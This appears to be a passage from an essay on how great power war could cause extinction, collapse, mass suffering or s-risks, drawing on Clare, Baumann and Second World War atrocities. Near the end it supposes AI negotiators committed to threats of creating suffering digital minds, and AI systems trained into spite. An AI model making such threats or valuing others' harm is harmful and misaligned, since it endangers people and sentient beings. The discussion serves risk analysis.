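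Such uncertainties multiply because the amount of soot in the stratosphere depends on how much fuel a city contains, what share of it burns, how much soot each tonne produces and what share of the soot rises high enough. If each were half of what researchers assumed, 150 million tonnes would become about 9 million, and the famine would fall between those in the first two rows of the table.

The number of weapons matters too. The National Academies committee expected countries to use about half their arsenals, and its largest scenario had 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as Xia's. If soot scaled with the number of warheads, there would still be about 68 million tonnes, more than in the worst scenario for a war between India and Pakistan. The Los Alamos result was for only 100 small weapons, so it cannot show what thousands of larger ones would do.

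Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that university and civilian researchers tend to predict severe cooling after a nuclear war, while researchers at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons affects their judgement, though he admits that many of the uncertainties are real. These interests are a reason to check the assumptions carefully, but they do not show which side is right. Both sides agree that severe cooling would follow if enough soot rose high enough. A United Nations panel is expected to publish its own assessment in 2027.

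### Why extinction is unlikely

A war would have to kill about 99.999% of the world's eight billion people to leave fewer than 100,000 alive. The largest war Xia models would still leave enough food for more than a billion people. All the explosions in the National Academies scenarios are in the Northern Hemisphere. Australia could probably grow enough wheat to feed itself, and New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries, though both might have to take in many refugees.

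For these reasons, most analysts think nuclear war is very unlikely to cause extinction by itself. 80,000 Hours puts the chance that nuclear weapons will directly cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 0.01%. The best reason to doubt this view is that nobody has modelled all the effects together. For example, the National Academies review excluded radioactive fallout, and Xia's team left out the extra ultraviolet light from a damaged ozone layer. But to cause extinction, the combined effects would have to kill even the best-placed survivors.

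Engineered pathogens weaken this argument because infected travellers can carry them far beyond the war zone. A government facing total defeat might release a pathogen and then be unable to control it. Biological weapons may also become cheaper to make than nuclear ones, and they would be harder for foreign inspectors to detect. Still, few governments would have a reason to deliberately release a pathogen that threatened everyone, including themselves, and remote communities could close their borders. 80,000 Hours guesses that the danger from biological weapons is similar to that from nuclear weapons, or possibly higher.

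Autonomous weapons could speed up a war so much that people had little chance to stop it. In principle, they could also hunt down survivors of a famine or pandemic. But they would need fuel, spare parts and working factories, which a war on that scale would probably destroy. Machines that could maintain and replace themselves would be much more dangerous, but they would require far more capable AI than today's drones have. Kyle Bogosian, whom Clare cites, nonetheless thinks autonomous weapons may do more good than harm by reducing death and suffering in war, though he is unsure how they would affect AI safety.

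The largest threat could come from something nobody has thought of. The historian Ian Morris estimated that the capacity of Western countries to wage war grew fiftyfold between 1900 and 2000, though he called the figure a "guesstimate". In the early 1930s, few military planners could have described a nuclear weapon. These examples are a good reason not to rule out worse weapons, but they are weak evidence about whether such weapons could kill everyone.

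### Collapse and recovery

A war could also destroy so much that the survivors could no longer run modern industry, medicine or government. This collapse would be an existential catastrophe only if civilization never recovered, or if the civilization that emerged was permanently worse.

Rodriguez considered a disaster that killed 99.99% of people and left 800,000 survivors. If they lived in 80 separate groups and each group had a 90% chance of dying out, the chance of every group dying out would be 0.9⁸⁰, or about 1 in 4,600. With 800 groups that each had a 99% chance of dying out, it would be about 1 in 3,100.

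This calculation assumes that each group's fate is independent of the others'. A nuclear winter or a pathogen could threaten all of them at once. A 1% chance of a single hazard killing every group would add far more risk than the chance of all 80 groups dying out independently. Small isolated groups therefore protect well against local famines and feuds, but much less well against a global threat.

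Clare thinks that if humanity survived, it would probably rebuild eventually, because people have already built an industrial civilisation from a small population once. The survivors would also have an advantage over their ancestors, since they could learn from books and salvage machines.

The recovery after 1945 is an imperfect guide to recovery from a much larger war. Under the Marshall Plan, the United States spent about $150 billion in today's money on rebuilding western Europe, and reconstruction worldwide cost trillions. 80,000 Hours points out that a much larger war could cost tens of trillions to repair and leave few healthy economies to pay for it. Survivors might also have to deal with fallout or an uncontrolled epidemic.

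A slow recovery would expose people to other disasters for longer. If rebuilding took 1,000 years, and each year had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster that killed the remaining population, the total risk would be about 1%. Clare considers this sequence unlikely because the war would have to leave humanity very vulnerable without killing everyone, and because he expects most recoveries to be fairly quick. The second reason seems weaker, because no global industrial civilisation has collapsed and been rebuilt.

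### How Clare reached 0.05% to 2%

In his later profile for 80,000 Hours, Clare estimated the chance that war would directly cause an existential catastrophe in the next century. He estimated the chance of extinction in two ways, then added a guess for wars that change humanity's direction.

He reached his lower figure by estimating the risk from each type of weapon. He took the 0.01% risk from nuclear weapons and guessed that half of it, 0.005%, came from major wars. He assumed roughly the same risk for each of biological weapons, AI, other future weapons and conventional war. Five risks of 0.005% add up to 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000.

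For his upper figure, he started from the 1.5% chance of extinction per century that Braumoeller's war statistics imply, and lowered it to 1%.

He then considered wars that would leave humanity alive but much worse off in the long run. He thought a war that killed 800 million people was about three times as likely as one that killed eight billion, but its long-term effects were much harder to predict. He guessed that these two considerations roughly cancelled out, so he doubled both figures.

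| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| War causes extinction | 0.025% | 1% |
| War permanently changes humanity's direction for the worse | 0.025% | 1% |
| Total | 0.05% | 2% |

The gap between the two totals comes entirely from the extinction step, where the high figure is 40 times the low one. Most of the disagreement is about future weapons. In the low estimate, biological weapons, AI and other new weapons together contribute about 0.015%. In Clare's 2022 model, new military technologies contributed 1% to 2%, roughly a hundred times as much. Nothing that happened between the two estimates could explain such a large difference, which shows how little anyone knows about weapons that do not exist yet.

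The doubling adds another large uncertainty because it assumes that a permanent change for the worse is as likely as extinction. Clare said it was really hard to tell, and his reason for treating the two as equal is the weakest part of the calculation. If such a change were ten times as likely as extinction, the range would be 0.3% to 11%, and if it were a tenth as likely, the range would be about 0.03% to 1.1%.

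Clare noted that his 2022 estimate matched Toby Ord's. Ord had put the total risk of existential catastrophe over about a century at one in six and guessed that great power war accounted for a tenth of that, or 1.7%. The match adds little support to either estimate, because both rest on personal judgement and Clare had read Ord's book.

### AI safety in wartime

Clare's range covers only a war's direct damage. A war could also make governments less careful with AI. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, argues that officials are more willing to take risks when they fear that an opponent will get a new technology first. Paul Scharre adds that armed forces may accept a higher risk of accidents than civilian users would.

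A government at war could also spend much more. At the height of the Second World War, about 75% of the German and Soviet economies supported the war effort, while today's great powers spend less than 10% on their armed forces. Spending on that scale would speed up development, so safety researchers would have less time to test each new system before a more powerful one replaced it.

Programmes begun in wartime can be hard to stop. The United States built the atomic bomb largely because it feared Germany would do so first. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the project continued, and American scientists tested the first bomb in July. A government might likewise keep racing to build superintelligence after the threat that started the race had gone.

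A great power war's effect on AI safety could matter more than its direct damage, even if that effect is modest. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI is 5% in peacetime and 8% if there is a great power war, and the chance of war is one in three. The possibility of war would then add one percentage point to the risk, which is 20 times Clare's low estimate for direct damage. These numbers are invented, and the effect could be smaller, because generals want weapons that obey orders and a government that took control of its AI companies might make them share safety research. But wartime leaders would probably care more about whether a system worked right away than about whether its successors would stay under control.

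### What the victors would do

Lock-in means that a regime or set of values becomes extremely hard to replace. A victorious great power could impose its own system on the rest of the world, then use AI surveillance to find and suppress opponents. Dictatorships often weaken when a leader dies and rivals fight over the succession. Medicine that greatly extended a leader's life, or an AI ruler that never died, would remove this weakness.

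The world wars are good evidence that victors shape what comes next. In the 1930s, fascists ruled several of the most powerful countries, and most of the world was autocratic. The Allied victory discredited fascism and preceded a wave of democratisation. The victors helped create the United Nations, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was a direct response to the war's horrors. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council are still the five main Allied powers or their successors.

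The same history is weaker evidence for permanent lock-in. The victors of the First World War created the League of Nations, but it failed to prevent another world war 20 years later. After 1945 the Soviet Union imposed communist governments on much of eastern Europe, but they fell within 45 years. But both settlements had powerful enemies outside them, and a worldwide regime would have none. Advanced AI might also let a regime control its population without relying on soldiers and police officers who could change sides.

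In his 2022 model, Clare put the chance that a great power war would lead to a global totalitarian regime at 1%, and the chance that such a regime would then become permanent at 1%, or 1 in 10,000 for both. With a 35% chance of war, the total is 0.0035%, far below the 0.025% to 1% he later gave for all permanent changes for the worse. The later figures cover more outcomes, such as flawed values becoming permanent without a dictatorship. But the lower estimate looks too low if a future victor had superintelligence, because a state that could win a world war with AI would already have many of the tools it needed to stay in power.

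A war could also have lasting effects without any lock-in. It might destroy the institutions countries use to cooperate, or leave a different state setting the rules for AI and biotechnology. If the world were about to make hard-to-reverse decisions about those technologies, even a temporary shift in power could matter for a very long time.

### Whether war is clearly bad for the long-term future

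Almost everyone agrees that a great power war would be terrible for the people who lived through it. Its long-term effect is less certain, because war could reduce some dangers and increase others.

A war could slow the development of AI. Fighting over Taiwan could halt the production of advanced chips, and missiles could destroy data centres that took years to build. If researchers used the delay to make AI safer, the overall risk might fall. But the war would also give governments a reason to spend more on military AI and to stop sharing safety research. A delay caused by war seems much less useful than one caused by an agreement, because the rivals would be less able to cooperate when development resumed.

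War can also persuade governments to build better institutions, as it did in 1945. 80,000 Hours accepts that the long-term effect of the Second World War was not clearly negative. However, much of the benefit depended on who won. Governments have sometimes learned from a narrow escape without fighting a war, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they set up their hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis. We can only study wars that left people able to rebuild, so war may look safer than it is.

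The hardest objection is that avoiding war might require giving in to a dictatorship. Clare gives the example of British and American rearmament before the Second World War, which may have made war more likely but also made Hitler's defeat more likely. The same problem could arise if the more responsible of two rivals disarmed to reduce tension and the other then won a war or became dominant without one.

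Suppose a concession would lower the chance of a great power war from 30% to 20%, and such a war had a 1% chance of permanently ruining humanity's future. The concession would reduce that risk of ruin by 0.1 percentage points. If it also raised the chance of a permanent worldwide dictatorship by more than that, it would do more harm than good. A very small change in a probability that nobody can measure could therefore determine whether the concession is worth making.

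This is a serious argument against accepting peace whatever the terms, but not a strong argument for war, because a government that fought to prevent a dictatorship might lose, or might become a dictatorship itself during the fighting. Many ways of reducing the risk of war require no concessions to a rival. For example, a working hotline or a more reliable warning system makes an accidental war less likely without helping either side dominate the other.

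## The suffering caused by past great power wars

Estimates of extinction and collapse consider how many people a war kills and whether the survivors recover, but not how long or how badly people suffer. A soldier who dies instantly and a prisoner who starves to death over five months each add one to the death toll, while a labourer who survives three years of captivity adds nothing.

The fullest records of this kind of suffering come from the Second World War. Four of its worst cases show what a great power war can make possible, but they are not typical of such wars.

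### Soviet prisoners in German camps

After invading the Soviet Union in June 1941, Germany captured 3.35 million Soviet soldiers in half a year. About 2 million prisoners died within a few months, according to NS-Dokumentationszentrum München's *Soviet prisoners of war*. Most of those who died in German custody starved or died of exposure. At Wietzendorf in northern Germany, prisoners sheltered in holes in the ground. In Belorussia, the only shelters were roofs without walls.

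About 3.3 million of the 5.7 million Soviet prisoners of war in German custody, or 57%, were dead by the end of the Second World War, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi Persecution of Soviet Prisoners of War*. Only 3.6% of British and American prisoners died in German custody. At that rate, about 205,000 Soviet prisoners would have died, so ordinary captivity cannot explain the other 3.1 million deaths. The museum attributes them to deliberate policy.

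The Nazis had regarded Slavs as subhuman long before 1941, but only the invasion of the Soviet Union put millions of Soviet soldiers in their power. Invasion and occupation also gave them power over most of the roughly six million Jews they murdered in the Holocaust. Germany itself had about half a million Jewish inhabitants in 1933.

### The siege of Leningrad

Germany besieged Leningrad from 8 September 1941 to 27 January 1944. Cartwright's *Siege of Leningrad* describes the siege as a deliberate strategy to starve a city of about 2.5 million people.

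At the worst point of the siege of Leningrad, in late 1941, most civilians received 125 grams of bread a day. Soviet authorities arrested over 2,000 people for cannibalism, according to *The Siege of Leningrad*, an article by the television channel History. In early 1942 the authorities evacuated some 500,000 civilians across Lake Ladoga. Cartwright puts the number of civilian deaths at one million, while The History Reader's *Siege of Leningrad* gives 700,000 to 800,000, around half a million of them in the first months of mass starvation.

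Germany caused the famine, but the Soviet government's wartime priorities in distributing food affected who died. Soldiers received rations, while most civilians had too little to survive on (The New York Review of Books, 2018). The government then suppressed information about the starvation until the mid-1980s.

### Unit 731

Unit 731 was a secret Japanese army programme that developed biological and chemical weapons in China from 1936 to 1945. Its staff infected prisoners with lethal diseases and operated on some of them without anaesthetic, according to EBSCO's *Unit 731*. They also spread disease among civilians, most notoriously in the city of Ningbo.

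Tsuneishi's *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* uses Japanese military records to document 850 deaths up to 1943. The most common diseases among these victims were plague, cholera and epidemic haemorrhagic fever. The true total is certainly higher, because the programme ran for two more years and its staff destroyed much of the evidence in 1945. EBSCO puts the deaths from experiments in the thousands and suggests that field tests killed many more.

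The programme began a year before Japan's full-scale war with China, after Japan's 1931 conquest of Manchuria had given its army prisoners whom no court would protect. The full-scale war did not create the programme, but it supplied more prisoners and a use for the weapons.

Great power rivalry later helped the perpetrators escape punishment. The United States gave many of them immunity in exchange for their data. China Daily (2022), a Chinese state newspaper, quotes an American report that judged the data's value to national security to "far outweigh" the value of prosecutions. The newspaper has a political interest in the story, but historians widely accept that the deal took place.

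### Forced labour under German rule

Germany used around 13.5 million foreign forced labourers within its own borders between 1938 and 1945, and about 25 million including those in occupied territory, according to NS-Dokumentationszentrum München's *Forced laborers*. Those in Germany included about 8.5 million civilians, 4.6 million prisoners of war and 1.7 million concentration camp inmates. These groups add up to more than 13.5 million, probably because some people moved between them.

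It is not always clear who counts as a forced laborer. Spoerer, in *Forced Labor in the Third Reich*, excludes civilians from neutral or friendly countries, since they could go home. But he finds the word "voluntary" hard to apply in occupied countries, where German officials pressured people to work.

The war created both the demand for these workers and the supply of them. Germany had sent millions of its own men to the front, and by 1942 its farms and factories could not have kept up production without foreigners. Its conquests gave it people to conscript for this work.

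Most of the labourers survived, so death tolls leave out much of the harm. If those in Germany worked for an average of two years, together they spent 27 million years in forced labour. The two-year average is invented, but any realistic figure would give a very large total.

### When states target civilians

Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, looked for patterns across wars between states from 1816 to 2003 and found two main reasons why governments deliberately target civilians. The first is that a government in a long war of attrition becomes desperate to win and to save its own soldiers' lives. Downes's example is Britain's naval blockade of Germany in the First World War, which was meant to starve the country into surrender. The second is that an invader trying to annex territory sees the inhabitants as future rebels, and so kills them or drives them out.

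Germany's war against the Soviet Union fits both explanations, since it began as a war of conquest and became a war of attrition. Unit 731's experiments don't fit either one very well, because killing prisoners in secret could not force an enemy to surrender or clear land for settlers.

Democracy does not seem to reliably protect civilians in war. *Restraint or Propellant* (Downes 2007) found that democracies killed more civilians in wars of attrition than in other wars. In wars of attrition, they killed about as many civilians as autocracies did, or perhaps more. Democracies also did not appear to kill fewer civilians in more recent wars.

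In *Victims of War*, a review of Downes's later book, the historian Hew Strachan (2008) disputed parts of this account. He pointed out that nobody knows the civilian death toll of the First World War even to the nearest million. He also thought Downes blamed the British blockade for too many deaths, since the German government had moved farm workers into the war effort and mismanaged food distribution. These objections matter more for how many people died than for whether Britain was targeting civilians.

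Strachan also objects that the type of government mattered more in the world wars than Downes allows. He argues that democracies attacked civilians partly because they believed that hungry or bombed populations would overthrow their rulers. If he is right, democracies may have had their own reason to target civilians.

*Hysteresis of targeting civilians in armed conflicts* also finds that between 1989 and 2010, governments and armed groups targeted civilians more often in conflicts lasting 15 to 22 years than in shorter ones. In these long conflicts, repeated attacks on civilians tended to become deadlier, although this effect seemed to last only a year. Most wars in this period were civil wars, so the results may not apply to great powers. Causation could also partly run the other way, because attacks on civilians could prolong a war by making the other side less willing to settle.

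### Conditions that recur

In all four cases from the Second World War, the victims could not leave. Camp guards held the prisoners and many of the labourers, and an army surrounded Leningrad. Captivity allows suffering to continue for months or years, whereas people fleeing a battlefield may reach safety.

Secrecy helped perpetrators in some cases but was not always necessary. Unit 731 depended on it, and Soviet censorship hid the starvation in Leningrad for decades. But forced labourers were a common sight in German streets and workplaces.

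Dehumanising ideology explains much of why Germany treated Soviet prisoners differently from British and American ones. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi Ideology and Soviet Prisoners of War* notes that the Nazis saw Soviet soldiers as a racial and political threat as well as a military enemy.

Revenge is harder to separate from other motives. About 1.1 million German prisoners, or a third of the total, died in Soviet captivity, according to Tufts University's *Soviet Union*, though official Soviet figures were 350,000 to 400,000. Many guards had lost relatives to the German invasion, but many prisoners were already starving when they surrendered, and Soviet civilians were short of food too. From 1943 the Soviet authorities organised the prisoners as a workforce, which gave them a reason to keep the men alive.

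War also gives governments emergency powers that people would resist in peacetime. In 1942 the United States used such powers to intern about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens. This was a serious injustice, but the government did not starve or murder them en masse. Captivity, emergency powers and racial hostility can therefore occur together without mass killing, and four extreme cases cannot show which further condition leads to it.

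### Why armies kept gas off European battlefields

The National Interest's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War (That Never Happenned)* (2017) points out that Britain and Germany both had vast stocks of poison gas in World War II. Yet armies hardly used it on European battlefields. Even governments that bombed cities and starved prisoners held back from using it against each other's soldiers.

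One explanation is fear of retaliation. In 1943 President Roosevelt promised that the United States would use gas only if its enemies used it first, which gave Germany and Japan a reason to refrain. Japan did use gas against Chinese troops, who could not retaliate in kind.

Gas was also less useful to Germany than its stocks suggest. Legro (2000) explains that many of Germany's newest chemical agents were not ready for use when the war began. Germany was then winning with conventional weapons and running short of raw materials, so it gave gas a lower priority. But Legro also thinks that fear of Allied retaliation significantly influenced the German armed forces.

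Neither explanation accounts well for American conduct in the Pacific. In a chapter of *The Culture of National Security*, Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald point out that American forces did not use gas against the Japanese even where it would have offered a clear military advantage and Japan could not threaten to retaliate in kind. They think a moral taboo against chemical weapons helps explain such cases.

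American soldiers' opinions partly support the idea of a taboo against using gas. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* uses a 1944 survey of enlisted men in Hawaii, in which up to 91% supported using gas against Japan. In the survey analysis, that figure combines the 24% who were willing to use gas first with the 67% who favoured it only as retaliation. Most of the men therefore opposed starting a gas war, but few objected to gas in all circumstances.

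Legal commitments alone explain little about which states used chemical weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use in war. Italy had ratified it but used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, while the United States refrained from using gas even though it had not ratified the treaty. The protocol may still have mattered by strengthening the taboo against chemical weapons.

Fear of retaliation seems to best explain why Germany and Britain did not use gas against each other, and the taboo against gas also seems to have contributed somewhat to restraint in the Pacific. But that fear protects only people whose side can retaliate. Germany murdered prisoners in gas chambers even though it did not use gas on the battlefield.

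### Why some prisoners fared better

The death rates of prisoners differed enormously within the same war.

| Prisoners | Captor | Share who died |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | Germany | 57% |
| German | Soviet Union | About 33% |
| British and American | Germany | 3.6% |

German officials justified their treatment of Soviet prisoners partly by pointing out that the Soviet Union had not signed the Geneva Convention on prisoners of war. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum considers this largely an excuse. Germany followed the rules only for certain groups of Western soldiers, according to the Nazi Forced Labour Documentation Centre's *Groups of Forced Labourers*. The Nazis regarded the British and Americans as racial equals.

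Fear of retaliation probably also helped protect British and American prisoners, because Britain and the United States held German prisoners. In 1941 the Soviet Union held few Germans, and German leaders expected to win within months. Ideology and the lack of any immediate threat of retaliation therefore both encouraged the mistreatment of Soviet prisoners, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

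Germany later put Soviet prisoners to work in its factories, but its need for workers protected them much less than one might expect. More than 1 million of them died as a result of the hard labour.

### Suffering without great power war

Great powers have also caused mass suffering without fighting each other. In *Civilized Barbarism*, MacDonald studied 193 cases of colonial war between 1816 and 2003. Three-quarters of the states in these wars targeted civilians, compared with less than a third in his comparison group. A long peace between great powers would have done little to help the people they were conquering. The Atlantic slave trade also did not depend on war between great powers. Over more than three centuries, traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships, mainly for profit.

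The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 is even harder to reconcile with the view that war is the main cause of mass suffering. Most estimates of the death toll fall between 15 and 45 million. China was not fighting a great power at the time. Its government had forced farmers into huge communes, local officials exaggerated the harvests, and the state took grain that villagers needed to live. It also kept exporting grain while people starved. Many wartime conditions were present, including censorship, extraordinary state power and difficulty leaving.

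The famine had some connection to great power conflict. Japan's invasion had weakened the Nationalist government and helped the Communists to win power in 1949. Mao Zedong also wanted China to overtake Britain in steel production, so international rivalry encouraged the policies that caused the famine. But his government could have pursued rapid growth without taking so much food, and preventing a war in 1959 would not have saved the people who starved.

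The effect of preventing great power wars on mass suffering depends on how much of that suffering they cause. Suppose they caused 40% of it, and a policy prevented half of them. Mass suffering would fall by at most 20%, and by less if some of the same governments still abused their own people in peacetime. The 40% is invented. Nobody has a reliable figure, because calculating one would require comparing deaths, years of captivity and torture on a single scale.

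War still deserves special attention because it can put millions more people under a hostile government's control within months, as it did in 1941. But suffering can also be reduced without preventing war. If Germany had treated its Soviet prisoners as it treated its British and American ones, over 3 million more of them might have survived. Outside inspection of prison camps and free reporting of food shortages could reduce suffering in both war and peace, though the governments most likely to cause such suffering are also the least likely to allow these measures.

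## How conflict could lead to suffering on an astronomical scale

No past war has caused suffering on the scale of an s-risk. Even Germany's starvation of prisoners and use of forced labour ended within a few years, when Germany lost the Second World War. S-risk researchers therefore cannot simply extrapolate from history. They describe the conditions needed for suffering on an astronomical scale, then ask which of these conditions great power conflict would make more likely.

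### What an s-risk needs that a war does not

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) requires that the suffering exceed all present suffering by several factors of ten, so even factory farming does not qualify, and neither would a third world war. If a war left all eight billion people in agony for ten years, that would be 80 billion years of suffering. A civilisation that kept ten trillion beings in the same condition for a thousand years would cause 125,000 times as much.

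One way to reach such numbers is to settle other planets, each with its own population of people or animals. Another is to create digital minds, meaning computer programs that have experiences. Anyone with such a program could make as many copies of it as their computers could run.

The suffering would also have to last. Wars usually end because one side runs out of soldiers, money or hope, so an s-risk would need a more durable cause, such as an industry that profits from the suffering or a ruler whom nobody can remove.

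Many of these scenarios could happen only if computer programs can suffer, and nobody knows whether they can. Baumann mostly takes the possibility for granted, though he does point out that animals evolved to learn from pain, so AI developers might find negative signals useful too. He adds that we might consider a sufficiently complex learning system capable of suffering. But a chess program can learn to avoid a bad move without, as far as anyone can tell, feeling anything. If no program can suffer, an s-risk would require enormous populations of living creatures, which would probably take much longer to create. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that digital minds could suffer should give the digital scenarios a fifth of the weight they would otherwise have.

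### Suffering as a by-product and suffering on purpose

Baumann divides s-risks into three kinds. One kind, the incidental s-risk, arises when suffering is a by-product of something else. Factory farmers do not want their animals to suffer, but miserable conditions make meat cheap. In the future, a company might run huge numbers of digital minds to do useful work, or an AI system might simulate people in distress to predict how real people would behave.

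In an agential s-risk, someone causes the suffering deliberately, out of sadism, hatred or a desire for revenge, or to carry out a threat. A natural s-risk involves no powerful agent. An example would be wild animals suffering on a great many planets. Great power conflict has little effect on natural s-risks, but it could contribute to the other two kinds.

How to prevent deliberate suffering depends partly on the motive for causing it. A government that threatens to cause suffering usually wants a concession, so it might be willing to make a different threat that worked equally well. A sadist wants the suffering itself, so he would not accept a substitute.

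### Four risk factors

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*, Baumann lists four conditions that would make s-risks more likely or more severe. The first is technology advanced enough to create suffering on this scale. Rivalry would probably speed up AI research, though a war could destroy the factories and laboratories it needs. Baumann thinks that when this technology arrives matters less for s-risks than for extinction. If civilisation survives long enough, it will develop every possible technology, and the outcome will depend on how people use it.

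The second condition is that leaders do not try to prevent s-risks, because they are unaware of them, indifferent to them or under too much competitive pressure to act. Great power conflict clearly increases this pressure. It could also make leaders more indifferent, since a government that fears defeat has little attention to spare for beings that cannot vote or fight.

The third is weak security and law enforcement, which would leave nobody able to stop people who want to cause harm. No police force can arrest the government of a great power, even in peacetime. Conflict makes this worse by weakening the international institutions that might at least investigate. However, rival governments watch each other closely, and one might expose cruelty that a friendlier government would overlook.

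Finally, s-risks are more likely if powerful groups have sharply opposed values and little understanding of each other. Such groups find it harder to agree even on measures to avoid suffering that require little sacrifice, and their conflicts are more likely to escalate. War propaganda tends to widen the differences in values and reduce understanding.

Baumann guesses that a world with all four conditions would be more than four times as bad as a world with one, because a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. For example, if only a few people cared about digital minds but the political system gave weight to every group's concerns, those few might still win basic protections. If so, great power conflict could be especially harmful because it affects several of the conditions at once. The argument is plausible, but no one has measured any of these effects.

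### Races that leave no room for AI welfare

The simplest way rivalry could lead to an s-risk requires no cruelty. In one scenario, two governments are racing to build advanced AI, and researchers in one country find signs that their systems may suffer during training. An investigation would take six months, but the country is only three months ahead, so officials postpone it. The systems turn out to be useful, and companies make billions of copies. By the end of the race, much of the economy depends on them, and many people have a financial interest in believing that the systems feel nothing.

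Even a small economic cost can be hard to accept in a long competition. If humane treatment of digital minds reduced a country's economic growth from 6% to 5% a year, a rival that ignored their welfare would have an economy about 60% larger after 50 years, assuming both started at the same size. A government might accept slower growth in a peaceful world, but not if it expected the rival to spend its extra wealth on weapons.

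Peace would not be enough to prevent this outcome, though. Factory farming grew because consumers wanted cheap meat and few people objected strongly, not because of great power war. But better technology may make suffering easier to avoid, as better stunning methods did for animals in slaughterhouses. Rivalry therefore matters most if humane treatment takes enough resources to affect the balance of power, but not so many that a government at peace would reject it.

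### Cruel and fanatical leaders

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann consider leaders with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic, manipulative or sadistic traits, with Hitler, Stalin and Mao as their main examples. They argue that such leaders take more risks, make threats more readily and are less interested in compromise, which makes conflict more likely to escalate. A sadistic leader with advanced AI could also cause suffering on a scale that no previous dictator could.

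War can help such people gain power. The Bolsheviks took over Russia in 1917 while it was losing the First World War. Hitler rose to power in a Germany still unsettled by its defeat in that war, and Japan's invasion of China helped Mao's Communists win power there. But defeat in 1945 led to much more humane governments in West Germany and Japan, and British voters removed Winston Churchill from office before the war with Japan was over. A great power war seems to make it harder to predict what kind of government will come next, which is dangerous if that government might make its rule permanent.

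Althaus and Baumann call the evidence for many of their links fairly weak. For example, historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders they already know did great harm. Political instability or extreme ideology might also explain the atrocities better than personality does.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* emphasizes ideology more. It defines fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, hatred of an enemy group and willingness to use any means, and finds that it was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. One of the two exceptions is the First World War, which the essay attributes mainly to competition between states. Great powers can therefore do enormous harm without fanatical leaders.

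According to the essay, people find fanatics' threats easier to believe than their promises. If a leader thinks you are evil, you will probably believe a threat to kill you but doubt an offer of friendship. This makes peaceful agreements harder to reach, and it gives fanatics an advantage in any contest of threats.

The essay also reports a survey about extreme punishment in six countries. Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people forever, and gave consistent answers to two related questions. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, the figure was 19% to 25%. These results need a lot of caution because only 1,084 of the 3,082 participants met the criteria for inclusion, the samples did not represent whole populations, and agreeing with an abstract statement online has no consequences.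 The survey suggests that the wish for endless punishment is not extremely rare, but it does not show that many people would act on that wish if they could.

A reader commenting on *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* objects that confident, mainstream ideologies can be dangerous too. The reader cites Indonesia, where between 500,000 and a million people died in 1965 and 1966 in mass killings that Western powers encouraged and supported with intelligence. The killings happened during the Cold War, so they also show how great power rivalry can lead governments to assist in atrocities they might otherwise condemn.

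### A permanent totalitarian order

A victorious great power might use AI to lock in its rule over the whole world. Althaus and Baumann point out that if the ruler were someone like Hitler or Stalin, nobody would be left to restrain the ruler's cruelty.

A permanent dictatorship that ruled only the Earth and its eight billion people would be an existential catastrophe, but it would probably not meet Baumann's standard of scale for an s-risk. It would become an s-risk if it spread to many planets or created digital minds and treated them terribly. A merely selfish dictator might do neither, or might treat digital minds badly only when there was something to gain. The worst outcomes require a regime that is permanent, very large and either cruel or completely indifferent to suffering.

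### A threat that both sides regret

Threats could cause an s-risk even if no leader was sadistic. Suppose states A and B are disputing a prize worth 100, and each has an AI negotiator that it can bind to a position. A flexible negotiator asks for 50 but will settle for 40. A firm negotiator demands 60 and threatens to create a vast number of suffering digital minds if refused. Carrying out the threat would leave the threatener 10 worse off. It would be as bad for the other side as losing 40, because people there care about the victims.

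| | B is flexible | B is firm |
|---|---|---|
| A is flexible | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 40, B gets 60 |
| A is firm | A gets 60, B gets 40 | A loses 50, B loses 50 |

If both are firm, their demands add up to 120, so nobody gets the prize and both negotiators carry out their threats. Each side loses 10 from carrying out its own threat and 40 from the other's. By then neither side gains anything from the suffering, but neither negotiator can back down. This is a version of Chicken, and the contest to commit first is called a commitment race.

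A government that wanted the best average result would choose to be firm if it thought there was less than a 10% chance that the other side would be. If each government puts that chance at 5%, being firm seems to be worth 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 50 = 54.5 on average, compared with 49.5 for being flexible, so both choose to be firm and each loses 50.

Accurate beliefs would reduce the danger but not remove it. If each side stood firm 10% of the time and the other knew this, both would stand firm in 1% of disputes. After 100 such disputes, there would be a 63% chance that at least one had ended with both sides carrying out their threats.

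In a recent research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk gives a similar example in which two AI systems both lock in demands for 60% of a resource before either can see what the other has done. A natural solution is for each system to promise to back down if it finds that the other has made an incompatible demand. But a rival that knew about this promise could exploit it by demanding more, so each side might prefer to commit unconditionally.

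Some experimental evidence suggests that AI systems can learn incompatible positions. In an older overview of its research, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes a game in which two players want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Players trained separately by a learning algorithm often reached a result that was worse for both than an available alternative. This was much less of a problem for players trained together. Rival states would presumably train their systems separately. But the players in this experiment were very simple, and more advanced systems could discuss the problem before choosing.

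The overview also considers how an AI system might come to value harming others as an end in itself. Humans may have evolved spite because it helped them punish cheats, prove their determination or weaken competitors. Training many AI systems to compete with each other could create similar pressures. It is an open question whether the resulting systems would want to cause suffering or only want their rivals to lose.

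### Surrogate goals

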